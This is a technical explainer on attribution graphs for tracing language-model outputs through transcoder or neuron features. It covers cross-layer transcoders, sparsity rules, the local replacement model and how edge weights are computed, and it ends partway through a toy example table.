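# Attribution graphs: tracing a language model's behaviour to a small set of internal features and testing whether they are necessary and sufficient

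## Features, circuits and what an attribution graph is for

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes stand for the pieces of text the model received, the internal units active on that text, and the candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered the value of a later one. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. No programmer wrote those computations. They exist only in the model's weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in their current form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), to narrow a behaviour down to a small number of units that people can name and then experiment on.

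### How a transformer produces a token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as simply the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no processing of its own. Attribution is possible because a later layer's input splits exactly into the contributions of the earlier ones.

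Two kinds of layer add to the stream. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the operation of a head comes apart into two halves. The query-key (QK) circuit compares positions and sets how much weight the head gives to each earlier token; this is where the head looks. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there. In symbols, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

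$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from the QK half, and $W_O W_V$ is the fixed matrix of the OV half. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The OV half explains how "Sally" gets from the earlier position to the later one. Only the QK half explains why the head picked out "Sally" in the first place, namely that "Aunt" stood in front of it.

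Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, in the simplest case one that turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies its own output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the more probable it is as the next token.

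Fixing the attention weights at their values on a given prompt makes an attention head linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. The MLP neurons are then the main obstacle to tracing influence through the whole model, because a neuron's response to two signals together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone.

### From neurons to features

A natural first step in tracing a network's computation is to work out what each neuron does. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, with considerable success. They found neurons that detect curves and dog heads, and used the weights to see how the network builds its curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to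 several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. They are a particular problem for circuit tracing because, if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be examined separately.

Olah and colleagues explained this by superposition: a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. That became the standard view, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, however, Cammarata abandons this explanation and holds that most neurons are readable as they stand.

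The standard remedy is to train a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity in a larger set of units, called features, with very few active at once. The first widely used version was the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations from the model, expands it into a much longer list of feature activations that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Because training pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, the features it learns tend to be active on a narrow range of text. To name a feature, a researcher looks at the passages that activate it most strongly and at the output tokens it promotes. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the tokens that contribute most include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames from Poland and neighbouring countries.

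The names researchers give to features are guesses, and some are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check theirs in one domain, two-digit addition, where every possible input can be run. They found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They expected mislabelling to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal, where no complete list of inputs exists.

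### Why transcoders replaced autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations at one point in the model, so its features describe what the model represents at that point. Tracing a circuit also requires an account of how one set of features produces the next. Researchers can place autoencoders before and after an MLP layer, but the step between them still runs through the MLP's own neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an autoencoder feature is usually a blend of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that following all of them is infeasible. A researcher can still measure the effect of one feature on another for a single text, but the measurement holds only for that text. For example, a researcher who finds that the Polish-surname feature helped to activate a later feature still doesn't know whether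 English surnames would have done so too, or whether the Polish-surname feature could be active on another text while the later feature stays off.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an autoencoder and a different target. It takes in what the MLP layer takes in and learns to predict what the MLP layer puts out. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

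where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ is the list of its feature activations. The first term penalises bad predictions, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The trained transcoder can then stand in for the MLP layer, and the neurons drop out of the analysis.

What remains is simple arithmetic. Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, the pattern in the residual stream that activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the stream when active. The direct contribution of a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

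$$z_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $z_s$ depends on the text, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights, so we can compute it for Polish surnames or English ones without running the model.

The change of target does not seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged each feature without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and could not interpret one and four respectively. These samples are too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but the method only needs them to be about as interpretable as autoencoder features.

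Unlike an autoencoder, which leaves the original MLP in place and describes its inputs and outputs, a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation with its own. This is a drawback because even a transcoder that predicted the MLP's outputs perfectly on its training data might compute them differently.

### One graph in words

To introduce their method, Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. "DAG" is a single token in this model's vocabulary, so the model has to produce all three letters in one step.

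To build the graph, they used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They held the attention weights fixed and traced contributions backwards from the "DAG" logit. They found three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

The path from "Digital" begins with three features, each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one supernode. An attention head carries the information to the final position, where it activates features that promote tokens with D as the first letter. "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A as the second letter and G as the third. These letter features activate others, including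 a group labelled "say DA_", and the paths converge on a "say DAG" feature that raises the DAG logit. Each word also has a weaker direct effect on the logit through attention heads alone. Separate features for being inside an acronym, and for being inside one that begins with N, also promote the same output.

"National" has almost no influence in this graph, which is odd because the model has to take account of the N already in the text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which a graph with fixed attention cannot show. Their guess is plausible, so a missing arrow in the graph may not mean that there is no causal effect.

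They then intervened on the original model, reversing the sign of each supernode's feature activations in turn and measuring the downstream effects. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the letter features that depended on it, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the arrows predict. This agreement is evidence for the graph, but the method somewhat favoured it. The researchers kept attention fixed during the interventions as well, and for each supernode they reported the range of layers in which the intervention lowered the "DAG" logit most.

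### Where the method came from

The term "circuit" comes from Olah and colleagues, who used it for a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models 21 months later, in December 2021, but only to models with one or two layers and no MLPs, and they reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. Two 2024 papers addressed that gap. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from fine-grained features, where earlier researchers had used whole attention heads or neurons. They also used these circuits to improve how well a classifier generalised, by switching off features that a human judged irrelevant to its task. Dunefsky and colleagues developed a version that uses transcoders and tried it on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

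Anthropic combined these strands in two papers in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for drawing such graphs on small open models, with a browser interface on the Neuronpedia website. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations later counted over 7,000 graphs made on that site. They reported that the replications mostly produced sensible causal accounts, with some uninterpretable components and some missing pieces.

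In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from fully decomposing models towards work more directly useful for safety, including investigating why a model misbehaved. Such investigations need to identify causes, which an attribution graph does not establish on its own. The graph describes a substitute for the model. Because researchers correct this substitute on every prompt to make its output match the original model's exactly, the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

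Showing that a path on the graph exists in the real model does not settle whether it caused the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento", so those features can control the answer. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model would still have answered "Austin" using only the direct path, and whether it could have done so using only the path through Texas.

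## Choosing the units and training the replacement model

To suppress the Texas features in a model, researchers first need a set of units that includes something like a Texas feature. The three practical options are to train a separate transcoder for each MLP layer, train one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the whole model, or use the model's own neurons. The later steps hardly depend on this choice, and Ameisen and colleagues, who prefer CLTs, say that per-layer transcoders and even neurons can still produce useful insights. But the choice does affect how long the paths in the graph are, how much of the computation stays unexplained and how many resources the work takes.

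### The cross-layer transcoder

A feature in a per-layer transcoder takes its input from one layer and has one decoder vector, for the MLP output of that layer. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also takes its input from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. In a model with 20 MLP layers, for example, a CLT feature at layer 5 has 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 5 to 20.

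For a single token, Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at layer $\ell$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, and $a^{\ell}$ is the list of activations. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

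$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors with which the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. In a per-layer transcoder this sum has only one term, the one with $\ell' = \ell$.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the predictions and the real MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, added up over the $L$ layers:

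$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The sparsity penalty discourages activity:

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off. Once a feature is strongly active, further activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. The penalty that Dunefsky and colleagues used grows in proportion to the activation, so it pushes down strong activations along with weak ones. The coefficient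 $\lambda$ again weighs sparsity against accuracy. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, without making fewer features active.

### What training achieves

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features on their 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features were active per token and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had a much higher error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many features and an average of 235 were active per token.

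Even an error of 11.5% often changes a model's prediction when it occurs throughout the model. The researchers built what they call the replacement model by substituting the CLT's prediction for every MLP output in the 18-layer model, with attention computed as usual. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would presumably be higher. The two models disagree partly because errors build up. The CLT learns from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives a residual stream that earlier predictions have already distorted. Attribution graphs avoid this by adding back the part of each MLP output that the CLT missed on the prompt under study.

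Larger CLTs reconstruct the model better, and their features score higher on automated ratings of interpretability. But the features also become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. When features are too specific, researchers have to merge them into supernodes by hand.

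### What a CLT gains over per-layer transcoders, and what it costs

The main gain from using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter paths. Models often repeat and strengthen the same information at several layers in a row, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph reduced them all to features at layer 1. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output took 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

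Short paths are easier to read and less likely to reach an error node, which represents the part of an MLP output that the features fail to capture. Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. On another prompt, the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The graph completeness score, which covers only the immediate inputs to each node, was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78). If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, a longer path loses more of its influence to them. The drawback is that the model may really have gone through the steps that a CLT skips.

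Training a CLT takes considerable compute and storage. For a model with $L$ layers, per-layer transcoders need $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for training CLTs, which the researchers tried on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers and about one billion parameters. Their CLT has 136 decoder matrices, where per-layer transcoders would have 16. With 65,536 features per layer, it has about 20 billion parameters. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to about four.

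These amounts are within a university group's resources. Draye and colleagues report that CLTs trained with the library on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs. Larger models may need more than such a group has, because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the training is worthwhile because it is done once, at the start, and benefits every later graph.

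### Dividing the active features among the layers

Some of the remaining error comes from how training enforces sparsity. With a sparsity penalty, researchers can't set the number of active features directly, so they have to retrain with different settings until they get the number they want. TopK avoids this by keeping only the $k$ most active features and setting the rest to zero. But if TopK is applied to each layer of a CLT separately, every layer has the same limit, even though the middle layers of a language model are much harder to reconstruct than the first and last ones.

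In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the features of all layers and, for each token, kept the 360 with the highest activation multiplied by decoder length. They tested this rule on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, against a CLT limited to ten active features per layer and one that used JumpReLU with a penalty. All three CLTs had 32,768 features per layer.

| Rule for sparsity | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Features that never fire | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
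|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The researchers counted a feature as never firing if it was inactive for about the last 8.2 million tokens of training. They averaged the two graph scores over 100 prompts. With the fixed allowance, more than 40% of the variance stayed unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK moved active features there: most of layers 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14 each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Reconstruction improved in 27 of the 36 layers and got worse in the last nine.

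Pooling improves reconstruction by only about half a percentage point, but its effect on the replacement score is clearer. The large gap in the table is between JumpReLU and the other two, but a better-tuned JumpReLU run might have wasted fewer features. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to its settings, and they used a different penalty from Anthropic's tanh formula. Reconstruction error also seems to be an imperfect guide to graph quality, since the JumpReLU version reconstructs worst and still has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features.

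They also cut the time for a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs, which alone made training 1.9 times as fast. The rest came from reading only the decoder vectors of active features, which is simple to program when every token has the same number of active features. Fixing the number per layer would also keep the programming simple.

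More features would reduce the error further, but slowly. In the experiments, the unexplained variance fell in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling the features removes about a tenth of it. If that trend continued well beyond the tested range, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

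If the units are the model's own neurons, there is no reconstruction and so no reconstruction error. In Llama 3.1 8B, as in most recent models, an MLP layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and SiLU is the function $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, with $\sigma(z)$ a number between 0 and 1. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. The last matrix, the down-projection, holds the neurons' output vectors.

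Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons seemed to be poor units for circuit research partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues, for example, had compared autoencoder features with the entries of $y$, after the down-projection. The architecture gives individual entries of $y$ no distinct role, but the nonlinear step acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which creates pressure during training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons. When Arora and colleagues switched from $y$ to $h$, their circuits for subject-verb agreement became about a hundred times smaller.

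They also changed how they scored the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps between a baseline and the real activation, and in their set-up it needed ten backward passes through the model. They used a method called RelP, which needs one. RelP runs the model normally and then computes gradients on a simplified version in which certain quantities keep the values they had on that prompt: the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation layers, and the factor $\sigma(z)$ inside SiLU. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

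$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the output under study, such as a logit, in the simplified model. If there is a contrasting prompt, the change in $v$ between the two prompts takes the place of the first $v$.

For a product $g \cdot u$ in the MLP, value times gradient gives $gu$ as the contribution of $g$ and $gu$ again as the contribution of $u$, which adds up to twice the actual total. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so the two contributions add up to $gu$ and the total stays the same from layer to layer. To score an edge, the method multiplies the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron with respect to that activation. It blocks the gradient at the MLP layers between the two neurons, which leaves only the direct effect.

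The resulting graph has no error nodes, but it uses a rougher approximation. Above its threshold, a transcoder feature responds linearly to earlier features as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, so if its gate is already well open, doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation. The simplified model predicts only a doubling. Researchers therefore have as much reason to check a neuron graph as a transcoder graph by intervening on the original model.

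Arora and colleagues tried the method on the Dallas question with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The agreement is striking because the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit, although Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand.

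### Whether people can read neurons

Neurons are useful units only if a reader can interpret them, and researchers trained transcoders because polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

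Much of the change comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings grew out of one another, though someone who looked only at the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how weak an activation one considers, so 90% is at best a rough figure.

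*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Its authors work at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata is also based. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and filled in its strong activations using only its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have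 repaired.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

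A neuron with several meanings makes the model's weights hard to interpret, but an attribution graph covers a single prompt, where it may be enough that the neuron makes one identifiable contribution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

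*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, questions how far the sparsity result generalises. It measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures need replication, since the group is new and this is its first post on the forum LessWrong. If confirmed, they would still not rule out small circuits, because a few hundred neurons could account for most of one particular answer even if predicting text in general takes hundreds of thousands per token.

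### Transcoders or neurons

However, Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and that both did substantially better than neurons. But they thresholded the neurons, setting every activation below a cut-off to zero. To draw graphs with the remaining neurons, they chose the cut-off at which those neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the simplest version, which keeps all the neurons.

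The objection is fair, although the two groups are partly asking different questions. If every node in the graph has to be readable, weak and obscure neurons count as unexplained, and Ameisen and colleagues were right to remove them. But the cut-off may also have removed influential activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are strongly positive or strongly negative, and a rule that keeps only high values would discard the negative ones. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not CLTs, so their work shows that neurons are a serious alternative but not whether a full neuron graph would be as easy to read as a CLT graph of the same prompt.

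For a team that plans to study many prompts on one model, a CLT still seems the better choice, because it gives the shortest paths and only has to be trained once. Per-layer transcoders need less compute and keep repeated steps visible, but their paths are longer and more traces end in errors. Neurons are most attractive for a model that has no transcoders yet, or one that is still in training, because a transcoder fitted to one version of a model may not fit the next.

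## Computing the graph for one prompt

Once a transcoder exists, computing a graph takes seconds or minutes. The software first runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation layers, the MLP outputs and the feature activations. It then uses these values to build a simplified copy of the model that is valid only for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this copy the local replacement model, and every arrow in an attribution graph describes a step in it.

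### The local replacement model

Unlike the ordinary replacement model, the local version adds back whatever the transcoder missed. At every token and every MLP layer, the software takes the real output $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$, calculates the error

$$\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$$

and adds it to the prediction as a constant. Each layer then passes on exactly the vector that it passed on in the original model.

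The attention weights stay at their recorded values, which makes every head linear. Normalisation needs similar treatment. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it, usually by dividing it by its root mean square. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, this is

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector $x$. Every component of the stream affects the denominator, so a feature that adds a large vector to the stream also tends to weaken every other signal in it. If the denominator keeps its recorded value, this side effect disappears and the division becomes multiplication by a constant. LayerNorm, a common variant, also subtracts the mean of the vector. That step is already linear, so Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, which applies circuit tracing to image generators, freeze only the denominator.

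The only nonlinearity left in the copy is each feature's threshold. On the chosen prompt, all of the copy's activations and logits equal those in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

### The nodes

The graph has four types of node. Some only add a vector to the residual stream, some only take their value from it, and features do both.

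| Node | One for each | What it adds to the stream | Vector that picks out its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | token in the prompt | the token's embedding | none |
| Feature | active feature at each token | its activation times its decoder vector | its encoder vector |
| Error | MLP layer at each token | the error $\varepsilon$ | none |
| Output | likely next token | nothing | that token's unembedding vector, minus the average one |

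A feature that is active at three tokens has three nodes, because it may have different causes and effects at each. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes, one per token for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP. Tokens can also represent images, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), where the model Gemma-3-4B converts an image into 256 vectors that are each treated as a token.

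Error nodes have no incoming edges because the software computes each error by subtraction. The software can compute the error's size and later effects, but it can't identify which features produced the error.

### The weight of an edge

The earlier formula for the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ applies only at a single token. The general one also covers influence that travels through attention heads:

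$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, or the vector from the table's last column if the target is an output. The Jacobian matrix $J_{s \to t}$ converts a change in the residual stream where $s$ writes into the resulting change where $t$ reads, with attention, denominators and all other features held fixed. Because everything between the two features is now linear, this Jacobian is accurate for changes of any size, whereas a Jacobian normally describes only very small changes.

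The Jacobian is a sum over all the routes from $s$ to $t$. At each layer along the way, a signal can stay at its token, which leaves it unchanged, or move to another token through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and its OV matrix. Suppose $s$ is at position $j$, $t$ is at a later position $i$, and a single head lies between them. There is only one route, and apart from normalisation the weight is

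$$w_{s \to t} = A_{ij}\; e_t \cdot (W_O W_V\, d_s)$$

In the acronym example, the features at "Digital" activate the "D" features at the final position through routes like this. If both features were at the same token, the signal could also pass directly through the residual stream, adding $e_t \cdot d_s$ to the weight.

For a cross-layer feature, the edge adds up the effects of all the decoder vectors that write before the target's layer:

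$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

For a source at layer 5 and a target at layer 9, the sum covers the decoder vectors for layers 5 to 8. For edges from token or error nodes, the embedding or error vector, respectively, replaces $a_s d_s$.

The standard procedure for computing gradients adds up all the routes, so nobody has to list them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The software sets the gradient at the point where the target reads the stream to the target's encoder vector. It then runs a backward pass through the frozen copy, blocking gradients through the attention weights, the denominators and the features. This yields the vector $g = J^{\top} e_t$ at every earlier layer and token. The weight of the edge from a source is the dot product of $g$ with the vector that the source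 added at that layer and token. One backward pass therefore gives the weights of all the edges into one target, and the software repeats it for every output and feature node.

Because the gradient stops at the features, each edge measures only a direct effect. If feature A raises a logit only by activating feature B, the graph has edges from A to B and from B to the logit, but none from A to the logit.

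The alternative is to switch features off one at a time and see how the output changes. This takes one forward pass per active feature (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). A full graph takes about as many backward passes, but each one gives a set of direct effects, while switching off a feature gives only its total effect on the output.

### Why the edges add up

A feature's input before its threshold, $h_t$, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the normalised residual stream. The stream is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, and in the local replacement model each of them reaches $t$ through fixed linear steps. The dot product can therefore be taken term by term:

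$$h_t = e_t^{\top} \sum_{s} J_{s \to t}\,(a_s d_s) + b_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + b_t$$

The sum runs over all earlier nodes, again with the embedding or error vector in place of $a_s d_s$ where necessary. The constant $b_t$ collects the biases, fixed numbers that the model and the transcoder add on every input. Many descriptions leave it out. For example, Yang and colleagues write the input as the sum of the edges alone, although their transcoders have biases. Mazur and colleagues calculate the constant separately and keep it out of the graph. The constant can matter when a feature is only just active, because it may be part of the reason the feature is active, and no arrow represents it.

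The equation holds for a feature's input before the threshold, not for its activation, because a threshold's effect can't be divided naturally among sources. If two edges of 1 together exceed a threshold of 1.5, for example, neither would have been enough alone, so assigning half the activation to each would be arbitrary. Mazur and colleagues add that the input is still informative when the feature is off, because the edges show which sources raised the input and which lowered it.

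*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, reports a small numerical check on a toy CLT with eight layers of 96 features each. Every input equalled the sum of its edges to within about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. When one feature in an early layer was suppressed, the cosine similarity between the changes the graph predicted and the actual changes (1 for identical directions) was 0.997 one layer later, 0.80 after two layers and 0.48 after six. Freezing the denominators barely improved the match. Most of the disagreement came from features that crossed their thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer. The toy has no attention, so these figures may not carry over to real models, but thresholds will cause the same problem there.

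Each graph is therefore exact only for the prompt and replacement model used to compute it. A different transcoder would give different features and edges for the same prompt, and those edges would also add up exactly. On another prompt, the attention weights, denominators, errors and active features would all change. For this reason, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

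### A toy graph

In an invented example, the graph has two tokens, three features, one error node and one output, and all biases are zero. Token 1 activates feature F1 at 2, and token 2 activates feature F2 at 1. Both features feed F3, which has a threshold of 1.5.

| From | To | Source activation | Weight $w$ | Edge $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | F1 | – | – | 2.0 |
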